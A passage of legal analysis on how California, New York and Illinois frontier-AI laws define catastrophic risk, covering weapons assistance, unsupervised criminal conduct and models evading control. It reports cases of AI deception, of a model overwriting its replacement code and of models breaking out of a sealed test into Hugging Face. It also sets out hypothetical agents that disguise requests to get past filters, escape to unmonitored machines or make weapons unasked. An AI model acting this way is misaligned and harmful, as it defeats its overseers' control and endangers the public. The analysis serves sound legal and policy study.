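*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines who could be convicted, mainly under UK law, when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction, when a user wants a crime committed, and when an agent hires unwitting humans. The state laws instead concern what a developer must assess and disclose. The paper's scenarios are still useful because the autonomous-conduct provision depends partly on whether the conduct would be a crime if a human committed it.

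Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires each risk to fall under only one heading. Summaries of SB 53 could easily lead readers to think otherwise, because they tend to present weapons and autonomy separately. Brookings, for example, lists a model "used to generate" weapon designs, and then a model that autonomously carries out harmful actions at scale.

### What it means to evade control

The control-evasion provision covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Neither law defines "evading" or "control". On a broad reading, a model evades control whenever it does something its developer or user did not authorise. On a narrow reading, it has to get round a restraint, for example by leaving a closed test environment, switching off a monitor, hiding its actions or carrying on after an instruction to stop.

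Ordinary English favours the narrow reading. An employee who overspends his budget has disobeyed his manager, whereas one who also falsifies the accounts to hide it has evaded her control.

Other parts of both laws support the same reading. Critical safety incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model", which could describe a model that keeps running because a network fault blocked the command to stop. That event does not resemble evasion, and the drafters used different wording for it. The provision requiring a published frontier AI framework refers to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which is close in meaning to evading control. Another kind of critical safety incident involves "deceptive techniques" against the developer. Since the drafters mentioned deception where they meant to require it, a model can presumably evade control without deceiving anyone.

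The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also separates the two ideas. It first describes a system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing instead of winning the race. That system pursued the wrong goal but did not evade human oversight. The committee then moves "beyond malfunctions" to models that showed a rudimentary ability to do so. In one example, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would help it pass a test meant to keep bots off a website. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was meant to go.

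The best evidence for the broad reading is in California's findings, which list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. Hacking matches the autonomous-conduct provision, and biological attacks match the assistance provision. Only the control-evasion provision could match loss of control, which is broader than evasion, so a California judge might read "evading" broadly. New York's findings contain no such list.

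But the broad reading would cover too much. If engineers relied on a model's bad advice and their dam failed, the model would in a sense have done something they had not authorised, because they wanted good advice. If that counted as evasion, almost any disaster that followed from a model's mistake would be a catastrophic risk, and the legislatures would have had little reason to list particular acts. The narrow reading is better, although its boundary is uncertain.

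Other definitions show how the drafters could have written a broader test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the AI literature and industries such as aviation and nuclear power and found no agreed definition of loss of control. Some definitions concern control and others oversight, and some require that humans have no clear way of regaining control. The state provision has no such requirement, so a model that evaded control only briefly could meet it. The paper also quotes a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that expressly includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". An agent that merely overstepped its instructions would meet that test.

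*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats loss of control in a company's internal use of AI as a state in which humans can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes. It also criticises SB 53 for lacking a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight.

The control-evasion provision covers an agent that evades its "developer or user," and the two may want opposite things. A weapon-maker may tell his agent to disguise its requests so that the developer's monitoring software misses them. An agent that does so evades its developer. Evading either one is enough under the wording, so the agent can fall under the provision even though it obeys its user.

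### The model advises and the human acts

The plainest example of assistance is a user asking for help with a weapon, the model explaining what to do, and the user doing it. The developer could dispute only the assumptions behind the table, such as that the explanation was expert-level and not already public.

An argument for applying the autonomous-conduct provision would rely on complicity. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise", and police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. By the same reasoning, a model's advice to a murderer would be murder if the same advice from a human would be.

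The argument fails because the drafters removed the words on aiding and abetting. It also fails in this case because a human is involved at every point between the model's output and the harm. The user reads each answer, asks the next question and decides whether to act.

The control-evasion provision fits slightly better. Developers usually train their models to refuse such requests, so the user may have had to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The model then gives an answer the developer tried to prevent. But the provision covers a model "evading" control, and here the user evaded the developer's control by tricking the model.

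### The agent acts and the human approves each step

When an agent places the orders, runs the software and arranges the work, and the human it acts for checks each step before it happens, the assistance provision applies unless "assistance" means only explanation, a reading that fits the statutes badly.

A human who reviews an agent's requests before approving them provides meaningful oversight under any sensible test, so the autonomous-conduct provision does not apply. A court could find that a principal who approved the requests without reading them provided no meaningful oversight, but that alone would not make the provision cover the weapons work, because making a weapon is neither a cyberattack nor a listed crime.

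Inattention matters more if one of the steps is the release. If the agent labels the release "equipment check" and the principal approves it unaware, he has not meaningfully overseen that act. The false label also gets around the one control he had, so the agent has probably evaded his control too. A single step can therefore bring a supervised project under all three provisions.

For most of the project, though, only the assistance provision applies. The autonomous-conduct provision would not cover an agent working for a careful weapon-maker who reads every line of its work, and neither would the control-evasion provision, since the agent does exactly what he approves.

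### One instruction, then weeks of work alone

In the hardest case, a principal tells an agent to make a CBRN weapon and leaves. The agent plans the project, divides the work, deals with setbacks and reports back weeks later. The principal then releases the weapon himself.

#### Whether this is still assistance

A developer has two decent arguments that the assistance provision does not apply. The first is that the agent is the maker and not an assistant. The second is that, because the autonomous-conduct provision expressly covers models that nobody oversees, the legislatures must have meant the assistance provision for models under human oversight. On that view the three provisions do not overlap, and an agent working alone can fall only under the second or third provision.

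The problem with the structural argument is that it would leave this case covered by neither provision. The autonomous-conduct provision does not list making a weapon, and an agent that follows its instructions is not evading anyone. Under the structural argument, an agent that asked its principal to approve every step would create a catastrophic risk, but the same agent would not if the principal removed the approvals, even though he would then need less skill and time. A legislature could write such a rule by accident, but a court is unlikely to conclude that it did so intentionally.

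The wording doesn't require it either, since the listed items can overlap and the assistance provision has no condition about supervision. As for the first argument, a principal who orders a weapon takes part in its creation, so it is fair to say the agent assists him.

The description fits less well if the principal drops out. Suppose the police arrest him in the second week, and the agent, which cannot know this, finishes the weapon in the fifth. Somebody else then finds and uses it. The agent was assisting him when it started, and its instructions have not changed. The better view is probably that it was still assisting in the creation that its principal began, just as a builder who finishes a house after the client has died is still carrying out the client's order. But a lawyer could reply that nobody can receive help he no longer wants or knows about.

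#### Whether the autonomous-conduct provision applies as well

Leaving the agent alone for weeks meets the condition about human oversight, because setting a goal is not supervising the work, but the agent's conduct does not include a listed crime.

The later killing could make the assistance a crime, since criminal law extends what Just Security calls secondary liability to people who assist a crime. On that view, knowingly making a weapon for a murderer would count as murder once he used it. Krook notes that UK law allows a person to be charged as a principal offender for helping, and that help can take "infinitely varied" forms.

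If any knowing help with a murder counted, the autonomous-conduct provision would cover an unsupervised agent that had done only the weapon-maker's filing, as long as its record showed what the filing was for. That breadth is a reason to reject the argument. The legislatures limited help with weapons to expert-level help, and they are unlikely to have written that limit into one provision and removed it in the next.

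Crimes that the agent commits along the way are a more promising route to coverage. An agent left alone might steal money for supplies or break into a company's network for information. Theft is a listed crime, and a cyberattack counts whether or not it is a crime. But the mass harm must also come from a "single incident involving" that act. If the agent steals materials in March and the principal releases the weapon in May, a developer would argue that these are two incidents and that all the deaths came from the second. The developer could add that California's drafters deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the whole project. On the other side, "involving" is a loose word, and the drafters may have deleted the phrase only to stop separate harms from being added together.

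A threat could also trigger the autonomous-conduct provision without a release, though this is uncertain. If the agent, unasked and unsupervised, demanded money from a city in exchange for not using the weapon, that would be extortion even before any release. For the threat alone to count, the payments or other losses would have to exceed a billion dollars.

#### Whether the agent has evaded control

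The agent is obeying the human it acts for, so it has not evaded that person's control, but it may have evaded its developer's. Spreading its requests over many accounts to avoid detection, or rewording them to get past a filter, counts as evasion even on the narrow reading. Simply doing the task while the developer's safeguards fail to notice does not.

For an agent that works quietly within its access, the case for coverage therefore depends entirely on the word "assistance". Neither statute defines that word, and the omission matters most for this kind of agent.

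### The agent also carries out the release

If the same agent also releases the weapon, still without supervision, the assistance provision covers both the making and the release, and the principal wanted both. Even a court that thought the agent had gone too far beyond assisting would probably find the incident covered by the autonomous conduct provision, because releasing a weapon that kills people is murder if a human does it with the necessary intent. Under California's Penal Code, murder by weapon of mass destruction is first-degree murder.

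The developer's argument that the principal's order counts as human oversight is weak, because a person can order an act without supervising it. If the principal instead watched the release closely, ready to stop it, the release would fall outside the autonomous-conduct provision, leaving only the assistance provision.

#### When a human carries out the final step

An agent may not be able to release anything itself. Krook points out that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through online platforms, including one set up for that purpose. An agent could pay someone to deliver a package without saying what was in it.

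That person's involvement does not amount to human oversight, because he doesn't know what the agent is doing and has no responsibility for it. His part in the release also doesn't prevent the agent's conduct from being murder. Criminal law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper as the perpetrator, and Krook quotes a textbook that describes the helper as "a puppet". A human who hired the courier, knowing what was in the package, would be guilty of murder, so the comparison with a human works.

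If the courier knows what he is carrying and chooses to release it, he commits the killing and the agent has helped him. It is again doubtful whether the conduct provision covers aiding and abetting. The assistance provision clearly covers this version, because the agent is helping both the courier and the human it acts for.

#### When the principal lies to the agent

The same doctrine can also help a developer, as it could in the case of the deceived model in the 2025 espionage campaign. If the principal tells the agent that the substance is harmless and the release is a ventilation test, the agent's conduct would not be murder unless its record contained enough warning signs to show that a human in its position would have been reckless.

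Imagining a human in the agent's place can give a poor answer here. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this method "the Fictive Approach" and criticises it for encouraging courts to overlook significant differences between humans and AI systems. A weapon-maker who lies to a human chemist risks a suspicious question or a call to the police, but with an agent he can keep starting over with a new story until it accepts one. The assistance provision avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the model was told.

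#### When nobody is hurt

Property loss alone can meet the harm threshold, but the autonomous-conduct provision might not cover an unsupervised agent that causes it. For example, an unsupervised agent could release a radiological weapon in an empty business district, injuring nobody but making buildings unusable and costing their owners more than a billion dollars. This would not be murder, and in New York it would not be assault either, because nobody was injured. In California it might be assault if people were within reach, because an attempt can be enough there. The autonomous-conduct provision does not list property damage, so in many versions of this event it would not apply, although the assistance provision would.

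### The agent goes beyond what its principal asked

The principal in this case may have wanted a weapon but not everything the agent did with it, or he may have wanted nothing to do with weapons.

If a principal tells an agent to make a weapon and keep it for him, and the agent releases it, the assistance provision covers the making, which he requested. That alone is enough for the whole incident to qualify. The autonomous-conduct provision covers the release, which nobody approved. Whether the agent also evaded his control depends on how it released the weapon. If he had locked the weapon away and the agent got the code by a trick, it evaded his control. If he had given the agent full access and merely expected it to wait, it disobeyed him, which is probably not evasion.

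Krook thinks a user is generally responsible when an agent commits a bigger crime of the same kind as the one the user wanted, if the user foresaw that possibility. He thinks the user is not responsible for a quite different crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw. The state laws don't need that distinction, because an agent's unrequested conduct counts if it fits any provision, whatever the user intended.

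#### A principal who never wanted a weapon

Krook also imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. In a weapons version, a trader would tell an agent to make his shares in a company more valuable, and the agent would arrange a chemical release at a competing company's factory.

The assistance provision fits this case badly. The agent was helping the trader with his investments, and a developer could fairly object that the trader had no part in creating or releasing a weapon. The provision does cover assistance "in the creation or release" without naming a recipient, and the agent did use the weapon to serve the trader's goal. But the objection is stronger, because otherwise the provision would cover a weapon that an agent made to please an appalled user and not one that it made for its own unexplained reasons.

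If people die from the release, the autonomous-conduct provision covers it, and the control-evasion provision isn't needed. But if the agent only makes the weapon, and someone else steals it and kills people with it, coverage depends on the control-evasion provision. The autonomous-conduct provision doesn't list making a weapon, and the expert-assistance provision doesn't apply because nobody asked for help making one. The control-evasion provision would apply if the agent had hidden the project from the trader or bypassed limits on its access. If the agent had openly recorded everything in a log that the trader never read, it would have evaded nothing on the narrow reading, and the incident might fall under none of the three provisions.

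#### The Hugging Face attack as an example

The clearest real example of an agent exceeding its instructions doesn't involve a weapon. OpenAI told its models to complete a hacking challenge inside a sealed test environment, but they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Bailey writes that, by OpenAI's account, the models worked around their constraints rather than forgetting them.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Fortune (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that the attack showed the need to take loss of control seriously. "There was no human in the loop, it was not intended," he said. The attack closely resembles what the autonomous-conduct provision describes. Leaving the sealed environment is also a good example of evading control, even on the narrow reading, because the developer had deliberately put the seal there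 as a restraint. The models' conduct therefore fits two provisions, although the harm was far too small to meet the definition as a whole.

The evasion was so clear partly because the test environment restricted the agent. Most users do not restrict their agents. An agent with broad access to a company's accounts can go far beyond its instructions without bypassing any restriction, so the narrow reading protects users who set no limits less than those who do.

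### The agent has no principal

An agent with no principal is hard to find, because someone has to start it. But an agent could end up without one in at least three ways. It could escape from its developer and copy itself to an unmonitored computer. Its user could start it and then die or forget about it. Or two or more other agents could create it without any human knowing.

If such an agent releases a weapon and kills people, the autonomous-conduct provision applies with little room for dispute, because no human is overseeing the agent. It may still be difficult to prove the mental element of murder from the agent's record. The control-evasion provision is therefore not needed to cover this case either, at least when the agent itself does the harm.

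The other two provisions matter when the agent makes a weapon and a human later uses it. The assistance provision can still apply, because a model can assist someone who isn't its principal. If the escaped agent offers its work to a terrorist, it helps him just as an agent he had hired would. If it makes the weapon for nobody and he finds it by chance, "assistance" is a strained description.

The control-evasion provision clearly covers an agent that leaves its developer's computers and hides. It does not cover the abandoned agent, because the user stopped paying attention and the agent did nothing to prevent him from stopping it. It also does not cover a copy of a publicly downloadable model that runs with no user, because the developer gave up control by publishing the model and there is no one else's control to evade.

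To cover the abandoned agent, a court would need to adopt the broad reading, under which operating without anyone in control is enough. California's finding about loss of control would support that reading, but the word "evading" and the separate use of "loss of control" in the list of incidents would not. An abandoned agent that makes a weapon without releasing it, and without committing a listed crime in the process, may therefore fall outside all three provisions. This is much rarer than a human ordering a weapon, which may be why the drafters did not address it.

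### Where the provisions overlap

The provisions overlap most often when an unsupervised agent does the whole job for a human who wants it done. The agent's work on the weapon counts as assistance, releasing the weapon usually counts as murder or assault, and the agent may also have evaded the developer's safeguards at the human's request, so all three provisions could cover a single attack.

The overlap doesn't matter under these statutes because all three provisions lead to the same result. The harm threshold is the same for each, and under both laws the incident need only involve a model doing "any of the following". A risk that fits two items still counts as one catastrophic risk, and developers don't have to choose which item applies.

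A developer could make two familiar arguments against overlap. The first is that a specific rule displaces a general one, so only the weapons provision applies to weapons. But courts use that principle to resolve conflicts, and two provisions that lead to the same result don't conflict. The second is that a court should not read one part of a statute so broadly that another part has no effect. But even if the assistance provision included agents that act alone, the autonomous-conduct provision would still cover other conduct, such as bank theft, blackmail and attacks on hospital networks.

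Overlap also limits the damage if a court interprets one provision narrowly. If a developer's unsupervised agent made and released a weapon for someone, the developer would have to defeat both the assistance provision, by contesting the meaning of "assistance", and the autonomous-conduct provision, by contesting the meaning of oversight or murder. If the agent only made the weapon, winning the argument about "assistance" might be enough.

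Real projects can move from one case to another. A person might start by asking a model questions, move on to approving an agent's purchases, and then leave the agent to finish unattended. The assistance provision covers the answers to the early questions, even if a court later decides that it does not cover the unattended work, provided the answers contributed materially to the harm and formed part of the same incident. The risk belongs in a developer's advance assessment if the model could foreseeably give expert-level help at any stage and that help could contribute to mass harm. The developer does not need to predict which stage a user will reach.

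## What neither provision covers, and how other laws word it

An incident that fits two of the three provisions is not a problem, but one that fits none is not legally a catastrophic risk, however many people it could kill. At least five kinds of serious harm fall wholly or partly outside the definition. Some gaps look deliberate, while others may come from the late redrafting in September 2025.

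Illinois recently passed a similar law without closing these gaps. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill (a stage before the signed act), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same three provisions, harm threshold and exclusions as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the signed law's definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York. Illinois lawmakers departed from California elsewhere, most notably by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. They seem either to have wanted a common definition or to have seen nothing wrong with it.

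Other texts differ more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, including two state bills and the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft from the US House of Representatives. The table draws on both.

| Text | Status | Main differences from the shared definition |
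|---|---|---|
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill, not close to passing in June 2026 | A threshold of 100 deaths; nothing on loss of control |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill at an early stage | Few; it has the lower threshold of 50 and covers loss of control |
| Great American AI Act | Bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026 | Harm need not come from a single incident |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code for meeting duties under the EU's AI Act | Adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation |

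### A supervised cyberattack with expert help

Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a weakness in several banks' payment systems and write a program that exploits it. He checks each part himself, then launches a single attack that shuts the systems down and causes $2 billion in losses. The assistance provision does not apply because it covers only CBRN weapons, and the autonomous-conduct provision does not apply because he supervised the model throughout. If the model had given him the same level of help with a nerve agent, the assistance provision would cover the risk.

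The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did not have this gap, because it also covered models that assisted in a cyberattack, whether or not a human supervised them. Restoring "assist" alone would not close the gap, because the definition now covers cyberattacks only when the model is unsupervised. It therefore also excludes a supervised agent that carries out the attack itself, and probably would have excluded the 2025 espionage campaign.

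In its findings, the California Legislature warned of "malicious uses" of AI and gave hacking as an example. Using a model to hack a bank is plainly a malicious use, but the definition covers the attack only if the person stops supervising the model.

A good argument for omitting expert help with hacking is that attack and defence look alike in computer security. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems, and those specialists ask models for the same things a criminal would. By contrast, hardly anyone has a lawful reason to ask for help with a nerve agent. If such help with hacking counted as a catastrophic risk, a developer might refuse to help the specialists too, and criminals could turn to a less careful company's model. Most cyberattacks also cause far less than a billion dollars in damage.

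The harm threshold already excludes ordinary break-ins, and neither law forbids a model from helping anyone. The laws would only require a developer to assess the risk and explain how it manages that risk. Human attackers can also cause enough damage to meet the threshold. US officials put the losses from NotPetya, the 2017 malware they blamed on the Russian military, at about $10 billion. If a model had helped write the malware under human supervision, the autonomous-conduct provision would not have applied.

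The case for the omission has also weakened since the laws were drafted. CSIS writes that Anthropic's Mythos model, released on a restricted basis in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities autonomously across major operating systems. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, briefly explored government review of such models before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June.

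The EU code instead treats cyber offence as its own category of risk, alongside CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes this risk as enabling large-scale attacks, including by making them easier for less skilled people. An attack can fall within the category even if a human supervises it.

The American bills are harder to place because CSIS describes them in two ways. Its summary lists cyberattacks as a risk that all of them cover, separately from crimes under minimal human control. Its fuller discussion refers to "a serious crime or a cyberattack with limited human control". The second description is closer to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a reader of the summary alone would miss this gap.

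### Bombs, drones and other conventional weapons

A truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, more than three times the number the definition requires. Even if a frontier model had given the bombers expert help, the risk would not have met the definition, because a conventional explosive is not a CBRN weapon and humans built and detonated the bomb. The definition also wouldn't cover a group that has an AI agent write software to coordinate a hundred armed drones if a person commands the attack. The autonomous-conduct provision would probably apply if the software ran on a frontier model that chose and killed victims unsupervised, so this gap concerns weapons that humans direct.

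The assistance provision would need a fifth category to cover these cases, such as any other weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

Limiting the list to CBRN weapons makes sense if the law's purpose is to track what AI adds. Lack of expertise is one of the main obstacles to getting many of those weapons, and a single release could kill thousands. By contrast, people have long made bombs without AI, and much of the information is public, so the public-information exclusion would leave some of the risk outside the law anyway. Mines, demolition firms and farms also use explosives or drones lawfully every day.

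This reply is persuasive for simple bombs but less so for drones. Coordinating many drones is a programming problem, and programming is one of the things models do best. A published manual on flying one drone is not "substantially similar" to working software for a hundred of them. The reply also assumes that the present list matches the weapons for which expertise is the main obstacle, but it could stop matching them as models improve.

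Federal criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" much more broadly, to include bombs, grenades and many rockets as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A jury convicted one of the Boston Marathon bombers, whose bombs killed three people, of using such a weapon. A definition that wide would be unworkable in SB 53 without the harm threshold, which would limit it to attacks on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing.

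Once an attack has happened, the kind of weapon makes no difference under the EU's rules because, as CSIS explains, they define a "serious incident" partly by the death of a person or serious harm to one.

### Routine work in decisive quantities

Suppose a chemist knows how to make a chemical weapon but has no staff and little time. She plans the project herself and has an AI agent do all the clerical work, which would have taken four assistants months. The agent never tells her anything about chemistry, but she would have given up without it.

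The model has clearly contributed to the harm, but routine tasks like these are probably not "expert-level" help, and clerical work is not a listed crime. The definition covers help based on its quality, not its effect on the project. The gap is limited to cases where a human does the planning, because planning is often expert work in itself.

A developer could fairly ask what it should do about this. Every capable model can fill in forms and compare prices, and the agent's work for the chemist may look exactly like its work for a bakery. There is no useful test for whether a model's clerical work is dangerous. If routine labour counted, developers would report the same risk for every model, and officials would learn nothing. Spreadsheets and email also save weapon-makers time, but nobody proposes to regulate them for that reason.

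Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent could let a person who would otherwise need four assistants work alone, without having to find four people who will not report her to the police. Removing the need for trustworthy helpers could matter as much as supplying scientific advice. It is hard to say how often weapons projects fail for lack of such helpers, but knowing this would settle much of the disagreement about this gap.

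The weapons clauses in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no such gap, because they applied if the model had caused or materially enabled the harm, regardless of how skilled its help was. The EU code's CBRN category is also based on effects, covering models that significantly lower the barriers for people who want to cause harm, or significantly increase the harm they could do, at any stage from design and acquisition to use. A shortage of labour is a barrier in the ordinary sense, so the chemist's agent could fall within the category. But "significantly" is no easier to apply than "expert-level", and the code does not resolve how to test for routine help.

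### A weapon made for nobody

In one of the five cases, an agent makes a weapon unasked and then stops. The definition does not cover this unless the agent evades someone's control or commits a listed act along the way, because the agent is helping nobody and making a weapon is not a listed crime.

The definition concerns risk, which narrows this gap. An agent that makes a weapon without instructions may go on to release it, and an unsupervised release that kills people would usually be murder if a human did it. A developer that can foresee the agent making the weapon can often foresee the release too, and would have to assess both under the autonomous-conduct provision. The remaining gap is harm caused by someone or something else. For example, a thief could find the weapon and use it, or it could leak from where the agent had left it.

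A defender of the current wording could add that legislators should not write rules for events that nobody has seen. Agents start from human instructions, and an agent that turned to weapons work on its own would probably have to hide it from its user or developer, so the control-evasion provision would apply. Criminal law also generally does not punish people who are only preparing to commit a crime.

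That comparison better supports closing the gap. Criminal law makes an exception for the most dangerous weapons, and California punishes unauthorised manufacture of a weapon of mass destruction even if nobody uses it, presumably because waiting for an attempt would be too late. The same reasoning applies to a model. The point about hiding is stronger, but it applies only if the agent has restrictions to get round, and some users set none.

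CSIS lists "the possibility of a model creating a CBRN weapon" among the risks that every American bill covers. That was accurate for SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, whose weapons clauses referred to "creation or use" without requiring that the model help anyone. SB 53 and its copies cover this risk only if making a weapon counts as assistance, which is doubtful when the model acts without helping anyone.

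The EU code may cover this case through its loss-of-control category, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An agent whose user has died or forgotten about it could fit that description even if it evades no one. Michigan's bill has no loss-of-control clause, so coverage would depend more on its other clauses.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the House draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm. Depending on the definition's other conditions, a developer might have to report that its model had made a weapon even if no one had been hurt. But the draft omits the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers, which is the only kind of critical safety incident in those laws that requires no injury.

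### Harm spread over several incidents

Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a hospital's network about every six days for a year, and each attack costs $20 million. After 60 attacks the losses come to $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. Whether the developer faced a catastrophic risk depends on whether the attacks count as 60 incidents or one.

The same agent carried out the attacks using the same method, so a court could treat them as a single campaign. The developer would argue that each hospital suffered a separate attack, and that California's drafters deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have joined the attacks together.

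The limit keeps small, unrelated losses from adding up to a catastrophic risk. If half a million unconnected criminals each used an unsupervised agent to steal $3,000, the total would pass a billion dollars without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. Consumer-protection agencies and the police already deal with that kind of harm. If every loss counted towards one total, any sufficiently popular model would eventually present a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer distinguish between models.

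That is a good reason not to add up losses from unrelated frauds, but it does not apply to the hospitals, where one agent caused all the losses. The deleted words set roughly the right limit, because the events in a scheme or course of conduct share a common plan.

The House draft goes further than SB 53's July 2025 draft did. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports the same threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but the Future of Privacy Forum found no requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The draft would cover the hospital attacks more easily than the state laws do. Someone could also argue that unrelated frauds count together, unless the draft's other wording prevents that.

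The EU code requires reports of much smaller events. CSIS lists its deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to someone's health, fundamental rights or property, or to the environment. Each hospital attack could qualify by itself, and officials might notice the pattern after two or three reports without having to decide whether the attacks were one incident.

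CSIS compares these events with the American casualty figures, but the European list only determines what companies report after something has gone wrong, while the American threshold also determines which risks developers must assess beforehand. The state laws' critical safety incidents are a fairer comparison, and some of them require much less harm. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts if it causes a single death or bodily injury. California and New York therefore already require developers to report small harms, though only in a few situations.

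### Objections to wider wording

Biologists and security researchers would have the most to lose from a broader definition. Large developers face penalties if they fail to follow their own frameworks, and a broader definition would require them to describe and maintain more safeguards. The cheapest safeguard is often a filter that blocks a whole subject. The model could then refuse to explain to a virologist how a pathogen infects cells, or to write a program that a tester needs to check a client's network.

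The existing exemptions would not protect them. In the New York State Senate's text, the exemption for accredited colleges and universities applies only to research "regarding artificial intelligence models", so it does not cover a university using a model to study influenza. The Illinois General Assembly's bill does not treat access for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model" as deployment. It adds "researching" to the wording used in California and New York, but the research must still be into the model.

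A new exemption for legitimate science would not solve the problem either. The definition covers what could foreseeably go wrong across all of a model's users, including a weapon-maker pretending to be a scientist. The developer would have to assess that possibility whether or not honest scientists had an exemption. Access for verified researchers is a more practical remedy, and developers can offer it under the current laws.

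The strength of the objection depends on which gap is closed. The assistance provision already gives developers a reason to be cautious about biology, so adding conventional weapons or combining related incidents would make little difference to a virologist. Adding help with cyberattacks would directly affect security researchers. Removing "expert-level" could affect nearly everyone, because the provision would then cover ordinary laboratory tasks that might form part of a weapons project.

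Legislators also have a political reason for restraint. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals on frontier AI won little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A wider definition might have reduced support for SB 53, although the business groups' recorded complaints were mostly about other things.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument supports the light duties in the three laws. It is a weaker defence of the definition, because a closed list of dangerous acts can also become outdated as the technology changes. A wider list burdens developers less under a law that requires only assessment and disclosure than it would under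 one that imposed bans.

### Possible redrafts and who could adopt them

The wording in this table is illustrative and does not come from any pending bill. Each entry is the smallest change that would close most of the gap.

| Gap | Possible change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised cyberattack | Add "providing expert-level assistance in a cyberattack" as a separate item | "Cyberattack" would need a definition that excludes authorised testing |
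| Conventional weapons | Add "or another weapon capable of causing mass casualties" | Long-standing public knowledge about explosives |
| Routine labour | Replace "expert-level" with "substantial" | Every capable model would qualify |
| Weapon made for nobody | Cover "assisting in, or carrying out," the creation or release of a weapon | "Weapon" is hard to define when no human has a purpose for it |
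| Several incidents | Add "or a series of incidents with a common plan or cause" | Deciding which causes are common |

The fourth change would accomplish the most with the fewest words. It would cover an agent with no principal, and it would remove most of the doubt about whether an agent that does all the work for a weapon-maker is "assisting" him. It would add little to developers' work, since a model able to carry out a weapons project would usually be able to give expert-level help with one. A difficulty would arise in rare cases. If a substance becomes a weapon because someone means to hurt people with it, then deciding whether an agent acting for nobody has made a weapon requires deciding what the agent meant. The legislature could handle this as the autonomous-conduct provision does, by imagining a human in the model's place.

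The change for routine labour is the least attractive because it would replace a vague limit with almost no limit. A developer could voluntarily address part of the problem by testing whether its agent can run a long project, not only whether it can answer hard questions.

From January 2028, New York's new office must publish a yearly report that may recommend updates to the law. Illinois's engrossed bill would require a similar report from January 2029. New York's office can also make rules, but only to interpret the statute. A rule might define "cyberattack", for example, but could not remove "single" before "incident". California wrote the definition but has the weakest arrangement for revisiting it, because its yearly review covers only other definitions.

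Congress could supersede all three states' laws. The House draft would require the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to recommend each year whether key definitions need updating. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, later split it into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), which announced the bill, describes a uniform national standard for reporting catastrophic risk but does not define "catastrophic risk".

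Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which makes its definition important. The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Under such a rule, any gap in the federal definition would exist nationwide, and a state could not simply amend its own law to close it.

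Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could reconsider the definition.

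## How developers define and test for the two kinds of risk

Both laws expect large frontier developers to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company therefore has to decide whether to treat an agent that does weapons work for a user as a CBRN risk, a loss-of-control risk, both or neither. The decision affects the company's tests and safeguards, since stopping a malicious user is a different problem from stopping a model that acts on its own.

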